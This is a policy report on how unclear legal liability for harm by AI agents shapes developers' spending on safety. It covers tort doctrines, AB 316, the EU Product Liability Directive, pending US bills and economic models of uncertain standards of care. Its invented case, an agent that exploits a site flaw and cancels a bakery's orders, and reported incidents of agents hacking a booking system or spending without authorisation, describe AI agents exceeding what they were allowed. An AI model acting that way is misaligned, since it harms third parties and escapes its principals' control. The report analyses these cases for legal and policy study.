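# Unclear liability for harm done by AI agents and its effect on developers' investment in safety

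## Who might pay when an AI agent causes harm, and what can be unclear about it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on other systems, such as websites, email accounts or payment services, with little or no human approval of each step. When an agent harms someone, tort law, the rules on compensation for injury, determines which person or company has to pay. In the United States, tort law is largely state law, and judges have developed most of it case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes of tort law: compensating the injured, deterring harmful conduct and punishing wrongdoers.

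Liability bears on AI safety through deterrence. A developer (the company that trains the model an agent runs on) has a reason to spend money on precaution if it expects to pay for accidents. Precaution means anything costly that makes harm rarer or smaller, such as training a model to do what people intend (alignment), testing it, limiting what it can reach, and monitoring what it does. But it is often hard to tell in advance which company would pay for an agent's mistake, how a court would judge that company's conduct, or whether insurance would cover the loss. Does this uncertainty weaken the developer's reason to take care?

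### An invented case

A restaurant group and a bakery buy flour from the same wholesaler. The restaurant group uses an AI purchasing agent, which a small software firm built on a large developer's model and runs on a cloud company's servers. A purchasing manager tells the agent to secure twenty tonnes of flour by Friday, but the wholesaler has none to spare. The agent finds a flaw in the wholesaler's ordering site that lets it edit other customers' accounts. Without being told to, it uses the flaw to cancel the bakery's standing orders and put the restaurant group's order in their place. The bakery shuts for nine days and loses $400,000 in sales.

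Milder versions have reportedly happened already. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, mentions a report that OpenAI's agent Operator spent a user's money without authorisation.

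The bakery could seek its $400,000 from several parties. The developer trained a model that will break into a stranger's account when honest methods fail. The software firm is an application builder, a company that only makes a product on someone else's model, and it let the agent change orders without asking. The restaurant group is the deployer, the business that put the agent to work. The purchasing manager is the user who set the task, although an employer normally pays for harm its employees cause on the job. The cloud company supplied only computing power, but Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article, that a cloud host should share liability if it recklessly disregards strong evidence that a model regularly does harm. The bakery might also seek money from the wholesaler, whose site had the flaw. Most of these companies will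 have liability insurers, and the bakery may have its own insurance against business interruptions.

### The rules a court could apply

Under negligence, a party pays only if it took less care than the law required, a level lawyers call the standard of care. To win against the developer, the bakery would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty, that the developer breached that duty, and that the breach caused the bakery an injury the law recognises. The developer can owe the bakery a duty even though the two companies never dealt with each other, because a company owes the general duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, as an article in Lawfare explains.

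The bigger obstacle is the kind of loss the bakery suffered. Courts readily recognise injury to people and damage to property, but they are reluctant to award damages in negligence for lost revenue alone, which lawyers call pure economic loss. Ramakrishnan concludes that a developer currently has no general duty to guard against such losses, even when its model does something that would be fraud if a human did it, and wants courts to create a duty for cases like that. If the agent had instead switched off a cold store and ruined the bakery's butter, the ordinary duty would apply.

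Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays for it, however careful they were. In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of accident liability, Shavell (2005) notes that the law reserves this rule mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful.

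Product liability makes the seller of a defective product pay for the injuries the defect causes, and in its strict form the injured person need not prove carelessness. The bakery could argue that an agent which edits other customers' accounts is defective, but it would first have to persuade the court that software is a product and not a service. Even then, it might still have to argue about carelessness. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, points out that most harmful AI outputs stem from training, so courts usually treat them as design defects. For those, the question is whether the maker could reasonably have made the product safer, which is close to the question in a negligence case.

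Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong, as an employer pays for wrongs an employee commits in the course of the job. If a human clerk had cancelled the bakery's orders to please the boss, the restaurant group might well have to pay. An AI agent is not an employee, so a court would have to extend the rule by analogy, and Ramakrishnan thinks the analogy fails in many cases, for instance once a model has left its developer's control. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) describe a related rule under which the deployer may be liable for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising the agent.

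When a court finds several parties liable for the same harm, some states apply joint and several liability, which lets the injured party collect the full award from any one of them, according to the entry *joint and several liability* in IRMI's insurance reference work. If the developer, the software firm and the restaurant group were all at fault, the bakery could collect everything from the developer, which has the most money, and the developer would then have to recover what it could from the others. Gabison and Xian expect courts to fall back on this rule when they cannot separate one party's contribution from another's.

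### How liability is supposed to produce precaution

A party's expected liability is the damages it would owe multiplied by the chance that it will have to pay them. In economic theory, a firm keeps spending on safety as long as each extra dollar reduces its expected liability by more than a dollar. Herbosch writes that a company may forgo an investment in safety if the claims it expects would cost less than the investment.

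Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developer can spend $150,000 a year testing what its model does when a website refuses a request. Without the tests, there is a 3 per cent chance each year that agents running on the model will do $10 million of harm. With them, the chance is 1 per cent. Under strict liability, the tests cut expected liability from $300,000 to $100,000 a year, a saving of $200,000, which is more than they cost. Under negligence, if courts require the tests, a developer that runs them owes nothing, so its expected liability falls by the full $300,000. In this simple example, either rule leads the developer to run the tests.

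If injured parties collect from the developer only one time in three, the saving shrinks to about $67,000 under strict liability and $100,000 under negligence. The tests then save the developer less than they cost, even though they prevent just as much harm.

Concern for ethics and reputation can also keep firms taking precautions when their expected liability is small. Herbosch grants that firms weigh both, and Ramakrishnan cites empirical work suggesting that the harm a lawsuit does to a company's reputation deters more than the damages themselves.

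Liability insurance can weaken the developer's incentive to run the tests. If the developer pays a flat premium and the insurer pays for every accident, the tests save the developer nothing. Economists call this moral hazard. If the insurer can see whether the developer runs the tests, it can restore the incentive by cutting the premium by the $200,000 in claims that they avert, or by refusing cover without them. Shavell's *On Liability and Insurance* (1982) analyses both situations. His later survey finds that customers will generally buy only partial cover when insurers cannot observe their care, so some incentive remains. The Cato Institute's *how insurance substitutes regulation* makes a stronger claim for insurance, that it turns "the vague threat of liability into a concrete set of harm-reducing measures", because insurers supply know-how that firms often lack. That depends on insurers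 knowing which measures work, which is difficult with a technology this new.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

Standard uncertainty means not knowing in advance how much care a court will require. A court might expect the developer to have tested its model on faulty ordering sites, or the software firm to have made the agent ask before it touched an order it had not placed. Axios describes the norms of reasonable AI safety practice as still emerging, so neither company can be sure. In economic models, a vague standard can make a company more careful, since a company unsure how much care is required may take more than it needs to. Calo thinks negligence law can still push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

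Allocation uncertainty means not knowing which of several parties will pay, or in what shares. Suppose the software firm had instructed the agent to stay within its own account, but the model did not follow the instruction. Suppose also that the developer's terms warned against unsupervised use, and that the restaurant group had switched off an approval step because it slowed down ordering. Each company can blame another. Gabison and Xian recommend that the companies divide liability by contract, but they add that legislators and courts must first clarify who owes what. Such a contract would also not bind the bakery, which did not sign it. If the software firm has promised to reimburse the developer, the developer can recover no more than the firm's assets and insurance will cover. A small firm may be judgment-proof, meaning it has too little to pay the damages it may owe.

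Proof uncertainty is about whether the injured party can trace and prove what happened. The bakery sees only that its orders have vanished. The wholesaler's records show an ordinary-looking session, and the software firm deletes its agents' logs after thirty days. Running the instruction again may not help because, as Gabison and Xian note, an agent's behaviour can vary between trials of the same prompt. Even complete logs would not establish that more testing would have prevented the cancellation. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it was more likely than not the cause of the harm. Shavell points out that if a company knows the probability that it was the cause will always be below 50 per cent, it will never pay, so liability gives it no motive to reduce the risk. Proof can sometimes be easier. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that when a driverless car runs a red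 light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. The same inference seems reasonable when an agent breaks into another customer's account.

Coverage uncertainty means not knowing whether an insurance policy pays for a given loss. Suppose the restaurant group's policy covers property damage and employees' mistakes but doesn't mention AI. Such cover is called "silent" because the policy neither names the risk as covered nor excludes it. It may be unclear whether a missing flour delivery counts as property damage, or whether an exclusion for deliberate hacking applies when no human intended any. The restaurant group therefore cannot tell how much of the risk it still carries, and the insurer has probably not asked how carefully anyone tested the agent. Affirmative cover, which names harm by AI agents as a risk the insurer will pay for, would remove much of the doubt.

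### Unclear liability and low liability

Each of these uncertainties is different from a low expectation of having to pay, though the two are easily confused. If Ramakrishnan is right about pure economic loss, it is fairly clear that the developer owes nothing for the bakery's lost sales, so liability is both clear and low, and tort damages give the developer no reason to prevent the next cancellation. A statute that made developers strictly liable for all the harm their agents do, and required them to carry enough insurance to pay for it, would make liability clear and high. Liability is unclear when the developer cannot tell which such outcome it will face.

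In the case of the $10 million accident, one developer might know that it would pay a third of the damages, while another has a one-in-three chance of paying everything and otherwise pays nothing. Both expect to pay about $3.3 million if the accident happens, and if they care only about averages, both will skip the $150,000 tests. Their incentive is weaker because they expect to pay only a third of the damages, and the second developer's uncertainty doesn't weaken it further. For injurers who often escape payment, Shavell describes raising the damages in proportion, here threefold. That would restore the incentive but make the outcome even less predictable.

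Unpredictability itself must affect developers' precautions in other ways. A developer may dislike risk and take extra care, or may ignore a cost that it cannot estimate. Its insurer may be unable to price the risk and so never reward precaution. Because some of these effects increase precaution and others reduce it, a reform that clarifies liability could do either, depending on how much it makes developers pay.

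Even if liability for the largest harms were clear, a developer could not lose more than it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than a trillion dollars choosing between two ways of releasing a model. One carries a 1 per cent risk of a trillion dollars of damage, and the other a 1 per cent risk of five trillion. Under strict liability, the developer stands to lose the same amount either way, so it has no incentive to choose the safer release.

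### The question in testable form

Suppose the amount a developer expects to pay for harm its agents cause stays the same, but it becomes harder to predict who will pay, by what standard, on what proof or under which policy. Does the developer then spend less on alignment, testing, containment and monitoring?

Statutes and court decisions can establish how much of the law is unsettled, but not how companies respond to it. Economic models can show which way uncertainty should push a firm, given assumptions about what the firm knows and wants, but not whether AI developers fit those assumptions. Experiments come closest to addressing this report's question, because an experimenter can vary the uncertainty while holding the expected payment constant. However, the subjects usually play for small sums and do not run companies. Field studies of other industries cover real decisions with real money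 at stake, but their effects are hard to interpret because a change in the law often alters both the level of liability and its clarity.

The history of cyber insurance shows how insurers behave when nobody is sure what a policy covers, but it is weaker evidence on whether their customers became more careful. The new market for AI insurance has the same limitation, though it can at least show whether insurers ask about precautions before they sell cover. The agent incidents and lawsuits of 2026 involve the relevant companies and technology, but they are few, and nobody can observe what the same developers would have done under clearer rules. Surveys, contracts and lobbying are the most direct evidence of what companies want from the law, but a company that asks a legislature for certainty may mainly want to reduce its liability.

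## What the law already settles, what it leaves open, and what pending bills would change

Nobody can sue an AI agent, because it is not a legal person. It cannot own money or owe damages, so a court that wants to compensate someone the agent harmed has to find a company or a human to pay.

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers could pay full price and claim the reduction afterwards, and the airline refused the refund. When Moffatt brought a claim, Air Canada denied that it was liable for information its chatbot had given. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, interpreted this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument, found that the airline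 had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812.

The decision binds no other court, and it is of limited help to the bakery. Moffatt's loss, like the bakery's, was purely financial, but courts have long let customers recover such losses when they relied on a business's careless statement. The bakery did not rely on anything the restaurant group or the developer told it.

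A lawsuit against Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants, extends the principle from the business that uses a system to the company that supplies it. Derek Mobley alleges that employers using Workday's tools rejected more than 100 of his applications because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was legally the employers' agent because they had delegated the work of rejecting candidates to it. The judge saw no reason to treat rejection by software differently from rejection by a person. In May 2025 the same judge let other applicants over 40 join the age claim. These rulings decided only that the claims could go forward, and they rest on anti-discrimination statutes, which would not help the bakery.

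### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316 added this rule to the state's civil code, and it took effect in January 2026. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, described it as a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

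The rest of the section limits what this achieves. A defendant may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on defences and evidence (California Legislature analysis, 2025).

If the bakery's case arose in California, the restaurant group could not defend itself by arguing that the agent cancelled the orders without instructions. But the developer could still argue that more testing would not have prevented the cancellation, or that nobody could have foreseen it. The software firm could still point out that the restaurant group switched off the approval step. And because AB 316 creates no new duty of care, all three could argue that they owe nothing for lost sales.

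AB 316 bars developers from arguing that an agent caused harm on its own, but they may still argue that no reasonable developer could have predicted what the agent would do. The two arguments will be hard to separate, because a skilled lawyer can recast much of the first as the second. AB 316 mostly removes a defence that was already weak, and it leaves roughly the same uncertainty about which legal standard applies, how liability is allocated and what must be proved.

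### What American courts have yet to decide

Most states haven't settled whether software counts as a product. Product liability grew up around physical goods, and courts have often treated software as a service or a form of expression, but that may be changing. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The court allowed the claim only where it rested on defects in the app's design, not on the ideas the chatbot expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI over ChatGPT raise similar claims. Cancelling an order is less like speech than a chatbot's replies are, which should make the product argument easier for the bakery, though its loss would still be an obstacle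 to its claim.

The law also leaves unclear how much care in training and testing is reasonable. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents define how careful companies must be when they develop AI tools. Courts can apply the Learned Hand test, under which a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. The $150,000 tests in the earlier example prevented $200,000 of expected harm a year, so a developer that skipped them would be negligent. But if the tests cut the yearly chance of the $10 million accident only from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, they would prevent $100,000 of expected harm, and skipping them would be reasonable. No developer can measure its accident risk that precisely in advance, and a jury would have to estimate it years later.

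Industry practice may gradually help define reasonable care, because courts treat custom as evidence of such care, though not as proof. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that AI executives signed a commitment at the White House in September 2026 that sets out "layers of controls and audits" for companies to adopt. President Trump called it "morally binding", which is not the same as legally binding, but a plaintiff could still show it to a jury. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has since given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Once most developers have them, a developer without one will look careless. The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* project may also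 help, since judges often follow the institute's statements of the law.

Whether a business can recover pure economic loss depends on the state. In 2019 California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses recover income they lost because a huge gas leak had emptied the neighbourhood around them. New Jersey's highest court was more generous in 1985, when it allowed an airline to claim for business it lost during an evacuation caused by a railway accident. Under the New Jersey rule, the defendant must have been able to foresee harm to a particular, identifiable group. A wholesaler's other customers might qualify, but most states are closer to California. The bakery therefore has an arguable claim in some states but a weak one in most.

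Finally, even a careless developer can escape liability if a later event breaks the chain of causation between its carelessness and the harm. Courts usually ask whether the later event was foreseeable. If a caretaker had a duty to lock a door and forgot, a burglary does not normally break the chain, because the lock was meant to prevent burglary. By the same reasoning, a model's intrusion into a customer's account should not break the chain if the developer should have tested for such intrusions. This argument has become stronger during 2026 because AI companies have disclosed several cases in which their models hacked outside systems. A developer that knows of these cases can hardly claim that the next one was unforeseeable.

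### Can existing law cope?

Some scholars think that courts can answer these questions with existing law. Herbosch (2025) makes the fullest case in *Liability for AI Agents*, arguing that AI agents largely resemble traditional products and that the problems people call unprecedented have precedents. One precedent for dealing with uncertain causation comes from medical cases. When a doctor's carelessness may have cost a patient a recovery, some courts award the full loss multiplied by the probability that the carelessness caused it, a doctrine called loss of chance.

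Suppose, ignoring the problem of pure economic loss, there is a 40 per cent chance that proper testing would have prevented the cancellation. Under the traditional rule the bakery gets nothing, because 40 per cent is less than "more likely than not". Under the loss-of-chance rule it gets 40 per cent of $400,000, or $160,000. That rule would make a developer pay something even if its carelessness was never more likely than not to have caused the harm. But some states reject the rule, and those that accept it mostly confine it to medical cases.

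Herbosch also suggests treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable for the resulting harm. He wants deployers to be liable for harm when they understood an agent's risks and used it recklessly, because in such cases they can prevent the harm more easily than the developer can.

In September 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm made the related argument to a Senate subcommittee that the common law, or judge-made law, is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. He named state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices as usable tools. Calo and Lior told Axios much the same about negligence. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the Trump White House's former AI adviser, also prefer existing liability law to new rules, at least in public.

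Gabriel Weil, another law professor, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, and when an agent breaks into a system unprompted, there may be no human who intended the break-in.

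Tort law can run into the same trouble. An employer is vicariously liable for a clerk's actions only if the clerk has committed a tort. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an agent with no legal duties cannot breach one. There would then be no tort for which the restaurant group could be vicariously liable, and the bakery must instead show that a person or company was careless. If everyone involved took reasonable care, the bakery bears the loss, even though the restaurant group might have had to pay if a human clerk had done the same thing. Replacing the clerk with an agent would therefore shift part of the restaurant group's risk onto strangers.

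In practice, an injured party may also not know whose agent caused the harm. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) points out that an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident, and proposes attaching an identifier to each running copy of an AI system. Without some such identifier, even a clear rule about who pays may do little for a bakery that knows only that its orders are missing.

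The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Herbosch concedes that without his adjustments the present rules give too little incentive for safety, and Ohm asked Congress to make developers strictly liable. Weil's example of a careful developer who owes nothing shows low liability rather than unclear liability, since a developer sure of having taken reasonable care would know it was not liable. The camps do disagree about who should bear losses that reasonable care does not prevent, and about whether judges or legislators should decide.

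The common law may well adapt and compensate victims in the end, as the optimists expect, but until it does, developers must guess what it will require. Arnold (2023) warned senators that courts may respond slowly because they can rule only on the cases before them. When courts do adopt a new rule, they usually apply it to the conduct in the case, which may be years old. A court in 2030 could adopt loss of chance, or a broader duty to avoid economic loss, and use it to judge a developer's decision to skip tests in 2026.

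### The European Union's answer, and what it leaves out

The EU has settled more by statute. Its new Product Liability Directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until the same date to write it into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, injured people will mostly have to rely on the old rules until the state adopts the directive, because EU law generally does not let one private party enforce a directive against another before then.

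The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software unless it is supplied commercially. An injured person has to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to show carelessness.

Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product is defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The company can rebut either presumption. These rules would help someone whose only evidence is a session log that the company has deleted or that no outsider can interpret.

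The directive also reduces allocation uncertainty for the victim. It makes companies jointly and severally liable for the same damage, regardless of their contracts with one another. The developer of a model that another company builds into its product can be liable as the maker of a defective component.

But the bakery would get nothing, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. Property used exclusively for business and data used professionally are excluded. A company can also escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the member state has excluded that defence. It is still unclear how the defence will apply to models whose behaviour even their makers cannot fully predict.

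In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims based on fault. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National negligence law therefore still governs most of what the Product Liability Directive leaves out.

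AI agents have revived the argument over liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gap with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in light of incidents that happened during testing, before any commercial release. The new directive does not make a company liable for a product that it has not yet placed on the market or put into service, so harm from a model that escapes its test environment may be left to national law.

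### Naming the payer in advance

Britain has gone furthest, though only for cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim, who does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

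The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a requirement that a regulator approve a vehicle before it may drive itself on the road. To get approval, a company must accept responsibility to the regulator for how the vehicle drives and show that it has the financial standing to meet that responsibility. The Act also requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

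Under the two Acts, the victim knows whom to claim from, and the insurer, which has engineers and lawyers, takes on the job of proving what went wrong. The effect on the manufacturer depends on whether the insurer succeeds. If insurers rarely recover anything from manufacturers, the cost of accidents will stay in motorists' premiums, and liability will give manufacturers little reason to improve their software.

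It would be hard to copy this for AI agents. Unlike cars, they have no registry or compulsory insurance, and one person can start a thousand of them in an afternoon.

### American bills that would assign liability

Congress has enacted none of the federal proposals below. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

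The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released as a discussion draft in early December 2026. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A bakery that loses its orders to someone else's agent is one such third party. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

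Representative Lori Trahan released another discussion draft in October, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. That rule would remove standard uncertainty, because courts would no longer have to decide how much testing was enough. It would also make developers pay far more often, raising the level of liability as well as making it clearer.

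Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a narrower bill, focused on hacking, around the start of October, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Roll Call describes a plan to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Stanciuc describes the bill as making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, while a company can fail to set reasonable limits without knowing of the risk. Both versions specify who is liable but leave courts to decide how careful that party should have been.

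Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. It would create a federal right to sue over AI products. Developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of warranty and strict liability, according to the National Law Review, while deployers would be liable for unauthorised modifications or misuse. A deployer could ask the court to drop it from the case if the developer is available and solvent. That would settle much of the question of who pays, by turning first to the developer and then to the deployer if the developer cannot pay. The Act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm, so it would also raise developers' liability for agents they have already released.

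A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn likewise combines negligence, strict liability and warranty claims. It would also override some state AI laws, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. Replacing fifty state rules with one federal rule might make liability more predictable for developers than any particular standard of care would.

Advocates are also drafting bills for the states. The Future of Life Institute's *Product Liability Model Bill* (2026) would classify the most advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless a third party has substantially altered the model. It would authorise joint and several liability along the chain from developer to deployer. According to the accompanying one-pager (2026), contracts that push a developer's liability onto other businesses would be void, and courts would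 judge defectiveness by factors such as human control mechanisms and testing before release. The institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill* (2026) would cover only catastrophic harm, and victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect.

### Protection in return for safety measures

A safe harbour creates certainty by limiting liability. The legislature lists what developers must do and protects those that comply from some or all lawsuits. One attraction, ARI notes, is that companies with immunity can be more open about their practices.

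Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers that disclose information about their training data and evaluation methods, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use the tools would remain responsible for their own judgement. Congress had not enacted the bill by its proposed start date of 1 December 2025. In Illinois, a Senate bill from February 2026 would shield developers from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by reaching a suitable agreement with a federal agency, according to the summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

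How much this protection improves safety depends on what the list requires. If it includes the $150,000 tests from the earlier example, the developer has a strong reason to run them, since losing the protection could cost it far more. If the list requires only publication, the developer can publish, skip the tests and owe nothing. Either way, liability gives the developer no reason to take precautions that aren't on the list, and the legislature has to write the list in advance for a technology that changes every few months.

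Some proposals would protect users instead. Pearson (2026), in the Arizona State Law Journal, argues that end users of AI should be shielded from negligence claims because the models are too complex and unpredictable for them to judge. This would clarify the purchasing manager's legal position, and perhaps the restaurant group's, but leave the bakery with fewer parties to sue. Whether it strengthened the developer's incentive to invest in safety would depend on the bakery's ability to win against the developer instead.

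### Compensation without fault

The last option is to pay victims without asking who was at fault. The United States already does this for injuries from many common vaccines. Manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents, and people who believe a vaccine injured them must first claim from the fund that the tax supports. They still have to link the injury to the vaccine.

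A fund for harm by AI agents could help victims such as the bakery a great deal, particularly if it covered lost sales, and developers would know exactly what they owed. Its effect on safety would depend on how the government set the levy on developers. A flat charge per user would cost careful and careless developers the same, so it would give neither a reason to test. A levy that rose with a developer's record of incidents would reward testing, but someone would again have to prove which developer was responsible for each incident.

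## Economic models of an uncertain standard of care

Since the 1980s economists have modelled how a firm behaves when it knows only roughly how much care a court will demand. Most of the models describe drivers, railways or polluting factories, but they apply to anyone who decides how much to spend on preventing accidents. In these models, a vague standard can make a firm spend more or less than a clear one would, depending largely on how vague the standard is and how often the firm escapes liability for other reasons.

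### When the standard is known

Suppose a developer spends x million dollars on precaution. An accident would do H million dollars of harm, and its probability, p(x), falls as x rises. The best level of precaution minimises x + p(x)·H, the cost of precaution plus the expected harm.

Suppose the harm from an accident, H, is $100 million and its probability, p(x), is 1/(1 + x), where x is spending on precaution in millions of dollars. Without precaution an accident is certain. Spending $4 million lowers the probability to one in five, and $9 million lowers it to one in ten. The best level of spending is $9 million, because a tenth million would prevent only about $0.9 million of expected harm. These numbers are invented, but *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a similarly shaped curve. It assumes that a language model's accident rate falls as a power of the amount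 of data in its safety training. The paper considers everyday errors, such as bad advice, and excludes catastrophes.

Now suppose that courts apply negligence and everyone knows that they require 9. A developer that spends 9 owes nothing. One that spends slightly less is liable for any accident and expects to pay about $10 million. This jump in liability gives the developer a strong reason to spend exactly 9.

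The model represents proof uncertainty as q, the chance that an injured party brings a claim and proves whose agent acted, what damage it did, and everything else required except carelessness. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call an injurer whom nobody brings to court a "disappearing defendant". If q is 0.5, the developer still spends the $9 million needed to meet the standard, because its best alternative would cost about $13.2 million, made up of $6.1 million in safety spending and $7.1 million in expected damages. Ignoring the standard costs as little as meeting it only when q falls to 0.25, where the developer could spend $4 million on safety and expect to pay $5 million in damages.

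Strict liability is less robust to failed claims. With q at 0.5, a strictly liable developer would spend only $6.1 million, because meeting the $9 million standard would not free it from liability. A clear negligence standard can therefore preserve the incentive to take care even when many valid claims fail.

### When the standard is uncertain

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, dropped the assumption that the firm knows the standard. In their model, a firm chooses its precautions knowing only the range of possible standards and how likely each one is. It learns what the court requires afterward. This working paper was the basis for their 1986 article, and they discussed the legal applications separately in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984).

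Let F(x) be the chance that spending x turns out to be enough. With q added, the developer minimises:

x + q·p(x)·H·(1 − F(x))

The second part is the damages it expects to pay: the expected harm, multiplied by the chance that a claim gets as far as the question of fault and the chance that the court then finds the developer careless. At the cheapest level of x, one more million dollars of precaution saves exactly one million dollars of expected damages:

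1 = q·[−p′(x)]·H·(1 − F(x)) + q·p(x)·H·f(x)

Here −p′(x) is the rate at which extra spending lowers the probability of an accident, and f(x) is the rate at which it raises the chance of meeting the standard.

The first term on the right is the developer's saving from having fewer accidents. It is smaller than the benefit to society, which is the whole reduction in expected harm, −p′(x)·H, because the developer would have had to pay for only a share of that harm. This term alone therefore leads to too little care.

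The second term is the saving from looking more careful in court. Spending an extra million dollars on safety makes the developer more likely to meet the standard of care and avoid paying anything for an accident. Society gains nothing when the developer avoids liability, because the loss just falls on someone else, so this term pushes the developer towards too much care.

A low q shrinks both terms. Calfee and Craswell did not include q as such, but they analysed a defence with the same effect, under which a victim who was also careless recovers nothing. They found that this defence weakens the injurer's incentive to take care and creates no offsetting reason for extra care, because the injurer's precautions do not affect whether the defence succeeds.

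### A worked example

This example uses the same developer, whose best level of precaution is 9, and assumes that the court's standard is equally likely to fall anywhere within w of 9. The table shows the developer's cheapest choice of precaution in millions of dollars.

| Chance that a claim is brought and proved (q) | Standard known to be 9 | Standard between 7 and 11 (w = 2) | Standard between 4 and 14 (w = 5) |
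|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 11 | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 11 | 7.7 |
| 0.25 | 9 or 4, at equal cost | 4 | 5.1 |

In the top right-hand case, a developer at 9 has an even chance of being found careless, so spending another dollar saves it 50 cents through fewer accidents. That dollar saves it a further $1 by improving its chance of meeting the standard. Because the total saving of $1.50 exceeds the dollar spent, the developer keeps spending until it reaches about 11.2. With the narrower range, each dollar improves its chance of meeting the standard by more, and the total saving is $3. The developer then goes up to 11, where it is safe from liability.

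If half of all claims fail, these returns halve. With the narrow range, the return at $9 million is still $1.50, and the developer still spends $11 million. With the wide range, the return falls to 75 cents, and the developer cuts its spending to about $7.7 million. The developer switches from too much care to too little when the range extends about $3.3 million on either side of $9 million.

Uncertainty about the standard can raise precaution by itself. It can lower precaution when the developer also has a good chance of escaping liability, but it does not always do so. When only a quarter of claims succeed and the range of possible standards is narrow, the developer gives up on meeting the standard and spends 4. Widening the range raises spending to 5.1, because spending that little then has some chance of meeting the standard.

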